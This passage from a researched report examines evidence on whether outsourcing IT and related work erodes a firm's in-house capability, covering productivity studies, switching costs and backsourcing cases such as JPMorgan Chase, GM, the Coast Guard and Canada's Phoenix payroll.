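| Average score afterwards | 43 | 72 |

Of the 29-point gap in the bottom row, 24 points existed before any firm signed an outsourcing contract. A researcher who saw only that row might attribute the whole gap to outsourcing.

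The error can also make outsourcing look better than it is. Perhaps only strong departments have people who can write a good contract, so they outsource more readily. If forty strong companies and ten weak ones outsource, the clients average 67 afterwards and the other companies average 48. Outsourcing then appears to improve skills by 19 points, even though it lowers every client's score by 5.

One solution is to compare companies whose IT departments were equally strong to begin with. The table's rows for strong and weak departments each give the true loss of 5, but a researcher can only make this comparison with a good measure of initial strength. Another solution is to follow the same companies over time. The fifty clients in the table averaged 48 before they outsourced and 43 afterwards, which is again a loss of 5.

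Following companies over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them, but not of differences that change. Suppose a company's three best programmers resign in March, and its managers outsource the department in June because it can no longer cope. Comparing the company's skills at the start and end of the year would wrongly attribute the whole decline to outsourcing.

### Outsourced patents and missed rivals

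The most careful study of this question compares each firm with itself over many years, but it concerns patents rather than IT. *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing* (Reitzig and Wagner, 2010) used European Patent Office records on about 500 European firms between 1980 and 2001 to examine whether outsourcing one job makes a firm worse at a related job later.

The outsourced job was patent filing, which involves searching for earlier inventions to check that the new one is new, then writing the application. A firm can use its own attorneys or hire a law firm. The related job was attacking competitors' patents. For nine months after the patent office grants a patent, other firms can file an opposition, a fairly cheap procedure for getting it cancelled. To do so, a firm has to spot the patent in time, which isn't easy because the office receives so many applications (more than 140,000 in 2000).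 It must also know the earlier inventions well enough to find a weakness in the patent.

People who file patents pick up some of this knowledge. An attorney who searches for earlier brake designs every month learns which competitors are working on brakes. If an outside law firm does the searches, its lawyers learn this instead, but they don't know enough about the client's plans to see why it matters.

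In the main analysis of 373 firms, a firm that switched from filing all its patents itself to outsourcing all of them filed 27 per cent fewer oppositions, after adjusting for the number of patents it applied for. The average firm in the data filed fewer than two oppositions a year, so that is roughly one fewer every two years.

Reitzig and Wagner also report that the outsourced work itself improved. The more a firm used outside lawyers, the larger the share of its applications that succeeded. A manager who looked only at that share would have been pleased, and would have missed that the firm was getting worse at spotting competitors. Singh and Zack warned of a similar danger in IT.

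Reitzig and Wagner also tried to find out whether firms were forgetting what they knew or just missing chances to learn. Suppose a firm patents brakes and engines, and outsources half its filing. It could outsource all the engine filings, or half of each kind. If the problem is forgetting, outsourcing half of each should do less harm, because the firm still has people who know about engines. Reitzig and Wagner expected no such advantage if the firm was only missing new developments, since some technologies change faster than others and may need more attention.

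Firms filed more oppositions when the mix of technologies they kept in-house was similar to the mix they outsourced. Those with a perfect match filed 7 or 8 per cent more than those with no overlap, which is evidence of some forgetting but makes up for only part of the 27 per cent. The result was also less stable for older patents alone. Doing part of a kind of work in-house while buying the rest is called concurrent sourcing, and here it seems to have helped a little. The loss from outsourcing also appeared to rise in proportion to the share outsourced so, at least in these firms, keeping a small amount of work in-house probably preserved little skill.

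Comparing each firm with itself deals with the simplest selection problem, that some firms may always have been bad at patents. Reitzig and Wagner also controlled for the quality of the inventions, sudden changes in workload and several other possible causes, but they acknowledge that more complicated kinds of selection may remain. A company that loses interest in patents might close its patent department and stop opposing competitors' patents at the same time, which would look just like lost skill. Reitzig and Wagner also compared outsourcing and oppositions within the same year, which is rather soon for a firm to have lost skill unless the attorneys who knew the field left straight away.

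Oppositions are also an imperfect measure of what a firm's own people can do, because a firm can hire outside lawyers for this job as well. Firms that did so filed more oppositions. The estimates imply that a firm outsourcing both jobs would file about 30 per cent more oppositions than one that did both itself, but Reitzig and Wagner warn that their measure of who handled the oppositions is imprecise, so this figure may not mean much. Still, a firm can evidently lose a skill and then buy the result from another firm, as long as one sells it.

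### A turning point that few firms reach

Research and development (R&D) is closer to software work than patent filing is, because it also produces something new. Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, studied 3,966 German firms that had introduced new products, about a third of which outsourced some R&D. They used three rounds of a national survey covering 1998 to 2008, and measured success by the share of a firm's sales from products new to the market.

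They expected outsourcing to help up to a point and then do harm. Outside researchers bring skills and equipment that the firm lacks, but competitors can hire the same researchers, the firm's own ability to integrate knowledge declines, and managers have limited attention for contractors. The data fitted this pattern. Firms that outsourced more R&D had higher sales from new products, but each additional euro helped less, and eventually more spending was associated with lower sales.

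However, a firm with no R&D of its own reaches the turning point only when its spending on outsourced R&D equals 87 per cent of its total sales. Among firms that outsourced any R&D, nine out of ten spent less than about 4 per cent of sales on it, and 99 out of 100 spent less than about 38 per cent. Grimpe and Kaiser accept that firms rarely reach the turning point. For nearly all firms that outsourced R&D, outsourcing more of it was associated with better results.

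The turning point is also doubtful. Few firms spend anywhere near that much, so the estimate depends heavily on the type of curve the researchers chose. Their curve must eventually bend downwards if it flattens at all, so a benefit that only levels off could look like one that reverses. When they added firms' research partnerships to the calculation in a different form, the turning point for firms without partners was 64 per cent of sales.

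This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary amounts of R&D outsourcing don't damage a firm's results. It is weaker evidence about in-house capability, because a firm could successfully sell a new product that a contractor designed and nobody on its own staff could improve. Grimpe and Kaiser also found that outsourced R&D was more effective in firms that did more R&D themselves. Outside work seems more useful to a client that knows something about it, as with Weigelt's experienced banks.

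The study also doesn't solve the selection problem. Grimpe and Kaiser had on average only 1.2 observations of each firm, so they couldn't compare each firm with itself over time, as Reitzig and Wagner did. They corrected for leaving out firms that introduced no new products, and the results barely changed. But that correction addresses which firms innovate, and the more serious worry here is which firms choose to outsource.

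Bianchi and colleagues (2016), in *Organizing for Inbound Open Innovation*, call the evidence on buying in technology ambiguous and suggest that the effect depends on other factors, including how the client organises its own R&D. They look at whether the client has a dedicated R&D unit and whether it involves outside consultants. If such arrangements matter a lot, an average across all firms won't be very useful to any one of them.

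### Making a part and knowing about it

Most of these studies measure how much work a firm outsources and use that to estimate what it still knows. Kapoor and Adner (2012), in *What Firms Make vs. What They Know*, separate the two. They studied chip makers, which depend on components and materials that other firms often develop. A new generation of chips may need changes in those components or in how everything fits together, so the chip's developers must coordinate with the developers of its parts.

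Kapoor and Adner argue that firms that make their own components generally have an advantage when the technology changes, but that a firm can also extend its knowledge beyond what it produces. A study that records only whether a chip maker produces a component would group buyers that still understand it with buyers that don't, although they may be in very different positions when the technology changes. The same distinction would be useful in IT, where two banks may outsource the same systems and one may still employ twenty people who could run them.

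Knowledge may be a result of success as well as a cause, because a profitable chip maker can more easily afford engineers who study other companies' components.

### No test before the handover

None of these studies tested a client's skills before it outsourced and again some years later. Reitzig and Wagner come closest, since they followed the same firms for up to 22 years, but they counted oppositions rather than testing what anyone knew. The studies date from 2009 to 2017, and only Weigelt's deals specifically with how outsourcing a computer technology affects a firm's ability to use it.

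A direct test could be simple. Before the invented parcel company's contract began, a researcher could have asked its six programmers to estimate how long five proposed changes to the routing program would take and what might go wrong. Five years later, the researcher could have asked Ana similar questions about the version then in use. The researcher would also need a similar company that had kept its programmers for comparison, because the estimates of programmers there might also have got worse as the program grew.

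## If outsourcing erodes capability, why do productivity studies find gains?

The studies in the previous section mostly looked for lost capability. Other studies test whether outsourcing makes a firm more productive, meaning that it produces more with the same resources or the same amount with fewer. Most of those on IT outsourcing find that it does, and some handle the selection problem better than most of the studies that found losses. Anyone who argues that outsourcing erodes capability has to explain these results.

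### Credit unions that changed systems

Some of the strongest evidence comes from American credit unions, which are like small banks whose customers usually share an employer or a school. In *The Productivity Benefits of IT Outsourcing*, Knittel and Stango (2007) used regulatory reports on 13,573 of them from 1992 to 2005. A credit union could process its data on paper, develop its own computer system, run a supplier's software on its own computers, or connect to computers at the supplier's site. Knittel and Stango count the last two as outsourcing.

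Credit unions that connected to a supplier's computers had costs about 6 per cent higher than those that had developed their own systems, even after adjusting for size and services. Part of this gap probably existed before they outsourced, because less productive credit unions were more likely to outsource.

Knittel and Stango first compared each credit union with itself before and after it changed systems. To account for other simultaneous changes, they then used instrumental variables, which are factors that push a firm towards outsourcing but shouldn't affect its costs in any other way. One was the number of people eligible to join the credit union. If a hospital hires 500 nurses, its credit union may grow and need a new system, but the hiring is unrelated to the skill of the credit union's programmers. Another was the share of other credit unions in the same state that used each kind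 of system.

These corrections reversed the result. Between 1998 and 2005, outsourcing lowered a credit union's operating costs by more than 30 per cent compared with running its own system, after making little difference between 1992 and 1997.

A 30 per cent saving in a credit union's total operating costs is surprisingly large, because data processing is only one of those costs. A possible explanation is that outsourcing IT also reduces other costs. *The Real Savings from IT Outsourcing* (Han and Mithas, 2014) reports that it can lower sales and administrative costs, which are often four or five times as large as IT costs, although not every company achieves the savings it wants. But the estimate may also be too high. Very few credit unions still had their own systems by 2005, so the comparison increasingly depends on an unusual group. The instruments could also be invalid, for example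 if a change in one state's economy affected both its credit unions' costs and their choice of system. The finding that outsourcing lowered costs is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much.

Most of these credit unions also did what many people would call buying software rather than outsourcing. In 2005, about 70 per cent of them ran a supplier's software on their own computers, and they typically maintained the system themselves, often with their own IT staff. Credit unions that moved everything to the supplier's site saved about as much as those that didn't, so it seems that a credit union could get most of the benefit while still running its system day to day.

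### Firms and industries that buy IT services

Chang and Gurbaxani (2012), in *Information Technology Outsourcing, Knowledge Transfer, and Firm Productivity*, estimated how productive outsourcing firms would have been if they had kept the work in house. One method, matching, compares firms that were about equally likely to outsource. If two retailers have similar debts, efficiency and swings in sales, but only one outsources its IT, the other's productivity serves as an estimate of the first's productivity without outsourcing. Another method, switching regression, fits separate equations to firms that outsource and firms that don't, and tries to correct for unrecorded reasons for the choice.

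By these estimates, the firms that outsourced were more productive than they would have been otherwise. Chang and Gurbaxani attribute the gain to suppliers' accumulated IT knowledge, as Quinn had argued in the 1990s. The gain was larger for firms whose circumstances made them more likely to outsource, so a firm with good reasons to keep its IT in house can't count on the same benefit.

The gains also appear in figures for whole industries. In *Returns to Information Technology Outsourcing* (2011), Han, Kauffman and Nault studied 60 American industries from 1998 to 2006. They treated purchased IT services as an input to production, like labour or machinery, and found that they raised both output and labour productivity. An early draft, *Does IT Outsourcing Pay Off?* (2005), covers a shorter period and shows how they calculated the return. Spending 1 per cent more on IT services was associated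 with about 0.036 per cent more output. Because industries spent only 0.76 per cent of the value of their output on these services, an extra dollar was associated with about $4.74 more output (0.036 ÷ 0.0076).

Han and colleagues suggest that firms may be spending too little on outsourced IT. Alternatively, industries that buy many IT services may also be well run in other ways. Han and colleagues' measure also counts all purchased IT services, including work that the buyers' own staff had never done, which makes it less suited to the question here. *The Role of Information Technology Outsourcing on Output, Productivity and Technical Efficiency* also reports high returns from outsourced IT among Indian firms, higher than those from IT that firms didn't outsource.

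### What happened to banks after they outsourced

In *The Impact of Business Process Outsourcing on Firm Performance*, Fritsch, Hackethal and colleagues followed German banks that had outsourced payment or securities processing. In the 61 cases with complete accounts, the banks' return on assets typically rose by 0.06 percentage points over three years, while it fell slightly at banks that had kept the work in-house. The average return had been 0.19 per cent, so this was an increase of nearly a third.

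The banks spent no less on staff relative to their size, but they earned more for each euro of staff costs. Fritsch and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that employees who no longer had to process paperwork spent more time selling.

Other studies of company performance are less favourable. Fritsch and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies, not all of them about IT, and could draw no clear conclusion. One of the nine, by Jiang, Frazier and Prater, followed 51 large American firms for a year after they outsourced. Their costs improved relative to similar firms, but their productivity and profitability didn't. *The Aftermath of Information Technology Outsourcing* (Wang, Gwebu and colleagues, 2008) found that IT outsourcing mostly benefited particular business processes rather than the results of the whole firm. A company might process its invoices faster, for example, without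 any visible effect on its profits.

### Do the losses come later?

Perhaps outsourcing helps at first and does harm later. An engineer at one carmaker told Takeishi that this had happened at his company. Fiat's troubles also took about ten years to develop. If most firms follow the same course, a study that stops after three years will record only the benefits.

| Study | Time covered after outsourcing | Result |
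|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One year | Lower costs, no change in profitability |
| Fritsch and colleagues | Three separate years, then all later years together | Higher profitability from the third year |
| Knittel and Stango | Up to about seven years in the later period, averaged together | Costs more than 30 per cent lower |
| Han and colleagues | Nine years of industry figures, with no individual contracts | Stable gains |

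The measured timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. The German banks became more profitable than average only in the third year. Their advantage in cost efficiency did shrink after that, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Han and colleagues also cite Fixler and Siegel, who found that outsourcing lowered productivity in American service industries in the short run and raised it in the long run. Moving work to a supplier is disruptive, so it makes sense that some losses come early.

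These findings don't rule out a loss after eight or ten years. More than two thirds of the German contracts began in 2001 or later, and the accounts end in 2005. Knittel and Stango had data covering more years, but they estimated one average effect, which doesn't show whether the effect differed between a credit union's first year with a supplier and its sixth.

The stable gains in the industry figures don't rule out erosion either, because new contracts keep replacing old ones. Suppose every contract gains its client $3 million in the first year, $2 million in the second, $1 million in the third and nothing in the fourth, then loses $1 million in the fifth and ends. If one contract starts every year, then once five are running the industry gains $5 million every year, even though the gain from each contract keeps falling.

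### What the accounts leave out

A firm's accounts record what it spent and produced this year, but not whether it could replace its supplier or take the work back. Suppose the invented parcel company saves $200,000 a year by outsourcing its routing software. If Ana resigns and nobody replaces her, the company saves her salary too, and its measured productivity goes up. The loss appears only when the routes get longer or the supplier doubles its price, and a study that ends before then will count her departure as a gain.

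Reitzig and Wagner's patent study is the best evidence that this can happen, because the outsourced work improved while a related skill declined.

Still, a lost ability matters only if the firm is likely to need it. Knittel and Stango report preliminary findings that credit unions that outsourced their IT were less likely to disappear. Nearly a third of all credit unions disappeared in those years, mostly through mergers. If outsourcing had often left credit unions helpless, one would expect those that outsourced to have disappeared more often. They may have been fairly safe because several suppliers competed to serve them. A credit union that couldn't write its own software could still buy someone else's, although changing suppliers had its own costs.

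### Standard services and firm-specific systems

The clearest gains come from standard work. The German banks outsourced payments and securities processing. This work is highly regulated, and a few suppliers do it in much the same way for many banks, so a payments processor can learn most of what it needs from its other customers. Fritsch and colleagues expected little harm from outsourcing it, because back-office work has little effect on which bank customers choose. Fiat, by contrast, outsourced the design of parts that affected one another and helped determine how its cars drove, so a dashboard supplier had to learn what was specific to Fiat's car.

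How quickly the work changes may also matter. Fritsch and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 94 manufacturers by Gilley and Rasheed, in which outsourcing was associated with better performance in stable conditions and worse performance in changing ones. Weigelt's finding that heavy outsourcing weakened banks fits this pattern, because it came from internet banking when it was new.

This is probably the most useful explanation, but the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in country, period and method. A better test would follow firms that outsourced both a standard system and one specific to them. The German data also complicate the explanation, because banks with individually negotiated contracts gained more than those with the supplier's standard contract. Even standard work may therefore benefit from some tailoring, but only about eight of the 66 contracts were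 individually negotiated.

### Firms with little capability to lose

Productivity studies may find gains partly because some firms that outsource had little in-house skill to lose. A credit union with three employees and a paper ledger has no programmers whose knowledge could fade, and a firm with a bad IT department may gain a great deal by replacing it. Two findings support this explanation. Knittel and Stango found that less productive credit unions were more likely to outsource, and Chang and Gurbaxani found that the benefit rises with a firm's likelihood of outsourcing, which depends partly on the firm's efficiency.

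If this were the whole explanation, firms with weak IT should gain the most, but several studies suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues found that firms with stronger core IT capability got more value from outsourcing. In the published industry study, returns were higher in industries that invested heavily in their own IT. In the 2005 draft, industries that invested little had no statistically detectable gain. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to absorptive capacity, meaning that people who understand IT are better at managing a supplier and using what it provides.

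Both findings can be true, because running a system and making good use of a supplier take different skills. A bank might run its data centre badly but employ excellent analysts who know what to ask a supplier for. Its productivity would rise most if it outsourced the data centre and kept the analysts. Similarly, the industries that gained most bought more IT services than other industries relative to their output, but less relative to the IT equipment and software they owned. Outsourcing seems to have supplemented their own IT more than it replaced it, so their gains are poor evidence that a firm can safely give up its IT skills.

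### What an average gain can hide

Studies can correctly find that outsourcing pays on average even when a few firms lose heavily. If 100 firms each saved $1 million a year for ten years by outsourcing, but three of them lost control of the work and spent $100 million each to recover, the average firm would still come out $7 million ahead. Those three firms would each be $90 million worse off.

A small study may not include any serious failures. If one contract in a hundred ends in one, a sample of 61 contracts has a 54 per cent chance of including none (0.99^61). The German study could also have missed some failures because it required three years of accounts after the contract began, which would have excluded any bank that closed or merged before then. Knittel and Stango had a far larger sample and tried to correct for credit unions that disappeared.

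For that reason, the credit union result counts heavily against the broad claim that outsourcing usually does a firm more harm than good. If credit unions had often lost control of their data processing and paid heavily for it, average costs should have been higher. A credit union choosing among several suppliers of standard software can reasonably give this evidence a lot of weight. An aircraft maker deciding who will design its next wing should give it much less, because very few firms have made that decision and a single failure can cost billions.

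## Why is outsourced work hard to take back, and who has managed it?

The credit unions in the previous section usually had several suppliers to choose from, so they could do without their own programmers. A client whose system only one supplier understands is in a weaker position, because leaving may cost more than putting up with that supplier.

### Many bidders before the contract, one afterwards

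UBS's *Oliver Williamson* quotes the economist Oliver Hart, who uses a coal mine to explain the problem. The mine can't move, but many power companies could build a plant beside it, so at first there is competition. Once one company has built there, it can get other coal only by paying to ship it in, and the mine no longer has other potential neighbours. The two now have to bargain with each other. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, called this change the "fundamental transformation".

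With software, the client and supplier depend on each other because of what the supplier's staff have learned. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) points out that many suppliers may bid at the outset, but learning by doing can leave very few realistic bidders at renewal. Economists call it hold-up when a supplier uses this dependence to get better terms after signing.

Williamson thinks most people, suppliers included, do what they say they will most of the time. But nobody can write a contract that covers every event, and cooperation may break down when something unexpected happens and a lot of money is at stake. When the invented parcel company buys electric vans, for example, it needs a change that has no price in its contract, and only one firm can make a sensible offer.

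How much that firm can overcharge depends on what it would cost the company to replace it. Suppose the firm charges $300,000 a year. Another supplier would charge the same, plus $400,000 upfront to learn the program and move it. Doing the work in-house would cost $500,000 a year, plus $900,000 to hire a team and rewrite the program. Ignoring interest, the most the company should pay its present supplier each year is the yearly cost of the alternative plus the one-off cost spread over the years it still expects to use the software.

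| Years the company still needs the software | Highest price before another supplier is cheaper | Highest price before rebuilding in-house is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500,000 | $950,000 |
| 5 | $380,000 | $680,000 |
| 10 | $340,000 | $590,000 |

If the supplier doubles its price to $600,000 and the company needs the software for five more years, the company should move to another supplier. If no other supplier will take on a program full of unexplained rules, it should pay the higher price. Rebuilding the software would take about ten years to save money, and even then it would save very little. The supplier can overcharge most when the software is nearly obsolete, because the client has few years left over which to spread the cost of leaving.

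The supplier would lose out too if the client left, because its staff's knowledge of these delivery routes is worth little to anyone else. It therefore has a reason not to push the client to the limit. The client can also lower that limit by making it cheaper to leave. Williamson notes that a buyer can do this by asking for a more standard product, though such a product usually does the job less well.

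He also explains why owning the work doesn't solve every problem. Unlike an independent supplier, an in-house department doesn't keep the profit from working efficiently, and large organisations have more internal politics. Backsourcing therefore replaces one set of problems with another, and the new problems are sometimes worse than the supplier's high price.

### What credit unions paid to change suppliers

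Peukert (2010), in *Switching Costs and Information Technology*, estimated the cost of leaving an IT supplier, using data on 10,423 American credit unions and 178 suppliers from 1999 to 2009. More than 98 per cent of the credit unions outsourced their IT, counting those that ran a supplier's software on their own computers. By his figures, the average credit union stayed with a supplier for four years, and switching costs were about 3 per cent of annual expense.

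These figures make leaving look easier than it is. Peukert's records begin in 1999, so if a credit union had used the same supplier since 1985, its years with that supplier were counted from zero in 1999. Only about 5 per cent of credit unions changed supplier in any one year. At that rate, the average relationship would last about twenty years, not four.

The 3 per cent is also a share of all spending on office operations and outside services, which includes stationery, insurance and lawyers' fees. If, hypothetically, IT made up a tenth of that spending, the same cost would equal 30 per cent of a year's IT bill. For credit unions that had moved everything to the supplier's site, the estimated cost was slightly below zero. Peukert suggests that he may have missed some other influence on their spending, or that these services are so standard that a new customer has little to set up again.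 He calls the paper preliminary, and the 3 per cent is best treated as a rough guess.

Among credit unions that ran a supplier's software themselves, each additional year with the same supplier made a change less likely, but it made no clear difference among those that had outsourced everything. This fits Williamson's argument if the first group had more to relearn, although satisfied customers also tend to stay.

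It isn't safe to apply any of these figures to a custom system. A supplier to credit unions may have moved the loan records of dozens of similar institutions and can do it again, but only the present supplier has ever run the parcel company's routing program. Peukert studied moves between suppliers, and his sample left out credit unions that developed their own systems, so it can't show what it costs to bring work back in-house.

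Firms take outsourced work back less often than they change suppliers or renegotiate. *The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* opens by noting that clients often discontinue IT contracts, but most firms don't reverse their whole outsourcing policy. In a 2011 survey cited in InformationWeek's *General Motors Will Slash Outsourcing In IT Overhaul*, only 4 per cent of 513 technology managers planned to reduce their outsourcing. The evidence on bringing work back in-house on a large scale therefore comes mostly from individual cases.

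### JPMorgan Chase gets its 4,000 people back

In December 2002, JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of its IT, and the affected staff moved to IBM in early 2003. In September 2004, JPMorgan Chase (2004) announced plans to take back its data centres, help desks, desktop computers and networks. About 4,000 IBM employees and contractors working on the account were to transfer to the bank from January 2005.

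JPMorgan Chase said it ended the IBM contract because its recent merger with Bank One had made it large enough to run its own systems. It didn't cite IBM's performance. Bank One's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already cancelled similar contracts worth $2 billion with IBM and AT&T, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase terminates IBM outsourcing contract*, so the merged bank had managers who had done this before. An analyst interviewed by Bank Systems & Technology didn't expect other banks to follow. She thought the merged bank was different because Bank One had spent heavily on combining the systems it acquired through mergers and now ran them very efficiently.

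JPMorgan Chase lost little knowledge because most of the transferred staff had been away for only about two years and had kept running the same systems. A spokesperson said they "simply changed employers, not jobs". The bank also said the cancellation would have no material effect on its business, as techpartner.news' *JPMorgan chase cancels US$5 billion outsourcing deal with IBM* reports.

Some of those employees, current and former, gave a different account in CIO's *Backsourcing Pain*, describing low morale, delayed projects and routine tasks that nobody did. David Rosario, a network engineer, had to interview at IBM for his own job. He saw IBM cut the pay of most of the bank's consultants and then let many of them go. After he returned to the bank, his department planned to eliminate 12 jobs, including his, because Bank One's staff did the same work. He had already found another post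 at the bank.

The article relies on a small number of interviews, and the bank's spokesperson had an incentive to call the move smooth. Both accounts could be true, since a bank can keep its computers running while its new projects stall. Either way, the JPMorgan Chase case shows that bringing work back in-house can succeed when it happens early and the same people return, but not that a firm can recover skills it has lost.

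### General Motors hires an IT department

General Motors (GM) had outsourced for much longer. In 1984 it bought the IT company EDS, which took over almost all of GM's computing. In 1996 GM made EDS independent again but agreed to remain a customer for ten years. When that agreement ended, GM divided the work among six suppliers. Its head of IT, Ralph Szygenda, had first defined 44 standard IT processes for all of them, to make suppliers easier to replace. GM moved the work between suppliers without any serious system failures, according to CIO Insight's *GM Outsourcing Overhaul, 1 Year Later*.

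So GM could change suppliers, but it still had few IT staff of its own. Gardner Business Media's *GM Aims to Absorb Most of Its IT Work* reports that in 2012 only about 1,500 of the 10,000 people who handled GM's IT were its employees. Randy Mott, the new head of IT, planned to go from 90 per cent outsourced to 90 per cent in-house within three to five years. He complained mainly that outsourcing was slow. He told InformationWeek that when a GM business unit approved a project, "we start working on a contract, we don't start working on a project".

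In October 2012 General Motors (2012) announced that 3,000 Hewlett-Packard (HP) employees who already worked on its systems would join its own staff, so it didn't have to find all its new people on the open market. HP had bought EDS four years earlier, so GM was hiring from a company it had once owned. A supplier has a reason to accept the loss of staff to a customer if it expects more business from that customer. In the same announcement, GM gave HP new multi-year contracts for software and project services. JPMorgan Chase had also remained a large customer of IBM.

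About five years after Mott arrived, GM had brought 10,000 roles in-house and hired 3,000 recent graduates, according to Metis Strategy's *After five years of transformation GM CIO Randy Mott has the company*. This admiring profile by a consultancy measures success by the number of people hired. It is harder to tell whether GM's projects became faster or cheaper. Mott was also closing data centres and planned to eliminate at least 40 per cent of GM's 4,000 applications, so any improvement could have come from those changes.

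GM hasn't kept all those jobs. Business Today's *General Motors cuts IT jobs by 10%* (2026) reports that in May 2026 GM cut about 600 IT employees, more than a tenth of the department, while recruiting people with AI skills. Those figures imply a department of fewer than 6,000. Bringing work back in-house gives a firm the chance to keep the knowledge, but the firm can still lay off the people who have it.

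### The Coast Guard takes charge of Deepwater

In 2002 the US Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to modernise its ships and aircraft, in a programme called Deepwater. As systems integrator, the joint venture helped decide what the Coast Guard needed, chose suppliers and managed their work. Its two parent companies supplied much of the equipment. The Coast Guard chose this arrangement partly because it had too few people to manage such a large programme itself.

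The most visible failure involved eight patrol boats that contractors had lengthened from 110 to 123 feet. The hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats in November 2006. The Coast Guard had given up much of its control over the work but kept some of its ability to evaluate it. In January 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that Coast Guard engineers had warned about weaknesses in the design of a much larger ship, the National Security Cutter, before construction began. The programme went ahead without resolving their concerns.

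In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would become the systems integrator itself. It combined its purchasing offices into one directorate, gave its own engineers formal authority over designs, and used expertise from the Navy and the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships. Private shipyards still built the ships, but the Coast Guard took back the job of deciding what to buy and whether it was good enough.

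In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Coast Guard's programme could cost up to $2.7 billion more than the planned $24.2 billion, partly because the Coast Guard now understood better what it was buying. A client that takes back control may therefore seem to be doing worse at first only because it has discovered costs that were already there. The Coast Guard also still had trouble filling posts and relied on contractors for support. By 2011 the GAO put the possible cost at $29.3 billion and said that the Coast Guard couldn't achieve its approved plan within the budgets it was likely to get.

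### Canada lets its pay advisers go first

Canada's Phoenix payroll system was only partly a case of outsourcing. IBM adapted the software, but most of the clerical work moved from individual departments to a new government pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The case is still relevant because the government gave up experienced people before it knew that their replacement worked.

Those people were pay advisers, who knew how to apply the government's tens of thousands of pay rules. They would know, for example, what a prison guard should earn for a night shift while filling in for a supervisor. The government eliminated about 1,200 of their positions and planned for a pay centre in Miramichi with about 550 staff, expecting to save some $70 million a year. Many experienced advisers didn't move there, so much of the centre's staff was new.

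Canada's Phoenix pay system went live in two stages in early 2016 and soon paid many public servants too much, too little or nothing. By the middle of 2017, more than $500 million in pay errors was outstanding. The Auditor General, in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. When IBM estimated that the system would cost far more than the approved budget, the officials in charge removed or postponed functions and cut back on testing. They also had no adequate plan for paying people if Phoenix failed.

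The missing advisers therefore weren't the only cause of the failure. Even a full staff would have struggled with software that couldn't do parts of the job. But their absence made the failure much harder to contain, because correcting a wrong payment by hand takes somebody who knows what the right one would be. The government opened temporary pay offices and recruited former advisers to staff them. It couldn't restore the old arrangement because the old system was gone and its staff had retired or taken other jobs. In 2018 it announced that it would eventually replace Phoenix.

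### Finding the people who know the work

JPMorgan Chase and GM, the two companies that brought work home most successfully, could hire the people who were already doing it. The Coast Guard had kept some good engineers and could borrow others. Canada had to look for its former advisers one by one. Four well-known cases can't prove that access to experienced people made the difference, especially since JPMorgan Chase and GM also had plenty of money and suppliers that wanted to stay on good terms. But there is reason to expect it to matter, because people who transfer back bring their tacit knowledge, including what they learned at the supplier, so the client doesn't have to get it all in writing.

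That opportunity shrinks with time, because the supplier's staff also resign, retire and move to other customers. If, to use an invented figure, 15 per cent of the people on an account left it each year, 72 per cent of the original team would remain after two years but only 32 per cent after seven. JPMorgan Chase took its people back about two years into a seven-year contract. If it had waited until the end, it might still have found 4,000 people on the account, but far fewer who remembered why the bank's systems worked as they did. The later arrivals would still know how to run the systems, so a late return can succeed, as GM's apparently did, if the supplier has trained its new people and will let them go.

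A client that can't hire those people has to learn the work again. Researchers have studied this relearning much less than the decision to outsource, and *The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* mainly examines how switching costs affect a client's choice, not how the client rebuilds its skills. *Information Systems Outsourcing*, a review by Dibbern, Goles and colleagues of the research up to 2004, mentions a few companies that paid significant sums to get out of contracts and then rebuilt their own IT departments.

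*Exploring the Transition Phase in Offshore Outsourcing*, a case study by Williams and Durst, gives some idea of how long relearning might take, although the work in it moved from client to supplier. It uses 181 weekly status reports to follow a software project that a European company handed to a supplier in India. The transition took four years. For a long time the supplier couldn't absorb the client's requests as fast as they arrived, and nobody had planned the date when it finally took over all the work. Williams and Durst argue that people can learn only so much at once, so a firm can't make up for years of missed learning by squeezing the same teaching into a few months.

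This was one project, and others will be simpler. But here the client wanted the supplier to learn, whereas a client taking work back must learn from a supplier that is losing the business and may soon assign its best people elsewhere. Clients therefore have good reason to settle the terms of a handover before signing the contract, as some laws now require certain clients to do.

Some clients don't need to take everything back. Fiat recovered much of its skill while suppliers still did a large share of its design work, and the Coast Guard never built a ship. The parcel company could likewise hire two of the supplier's programmers to work with Ana, rather than pay $900,000 to rewrite its routing program. They couldn't maintain the whole program, but they could tell her whether a quoted price was reasonable and explain the odd rules to another supplier. The present supplier would then know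 that the company could leave more cheaply.

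## What must a client keep in house to stay in control?

JPMorgan Chase and GM could bring their IT work back in house because they could hire the people who were doing it. Most clients can't count on that, so they have to decide before signing a contract which of their own people to keep. The usual advice is to keep a small team of able people in certain roles. Toyota kept much more than that, and regulators require nuclear sites and banks to keep some capability in house.

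### Nine capabilities for an IT department

*Core IS Capabilities for Exploiting Information Technology* (Feeny and Willcocks, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1998) describes nine skills, intended as the smallest set that would let a company go on using IT well, whoever did most of the work. Feeny and Willcocks thought companies in the 1990s were wrong to argue about whether IT was core to their business. They grouped the skills around business plans, technical design and service delivery. The table instead sorts them by the three abilities a firm can lose through outsourcing, though only approximately, because several skills support more than one ability.

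| Capability | What the people who have it do | Ability it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Informed buying | Study the market, choose suppliers and lead the negotiations | Evaluating |
| Contract monitoring | Compare each supplier's results with the contract and with what other suppliers achieve | Evaluating |
| Business systems thinking | Work out what new technology could do for the company, and so what to ask for | Evaluating |
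| Architecture planning | Plan how the systems fit together and what the company will need later | Evaluating and taking back |
| Contract facilitation | Settle day-to-day problems between the company's staff and its suppliers | Supervising |
| Relationship building | Help managers and technical staff to understand each other | Supervising |
| Vendor development | Look for useful things a supplier could do beyond the contract | Supervising |
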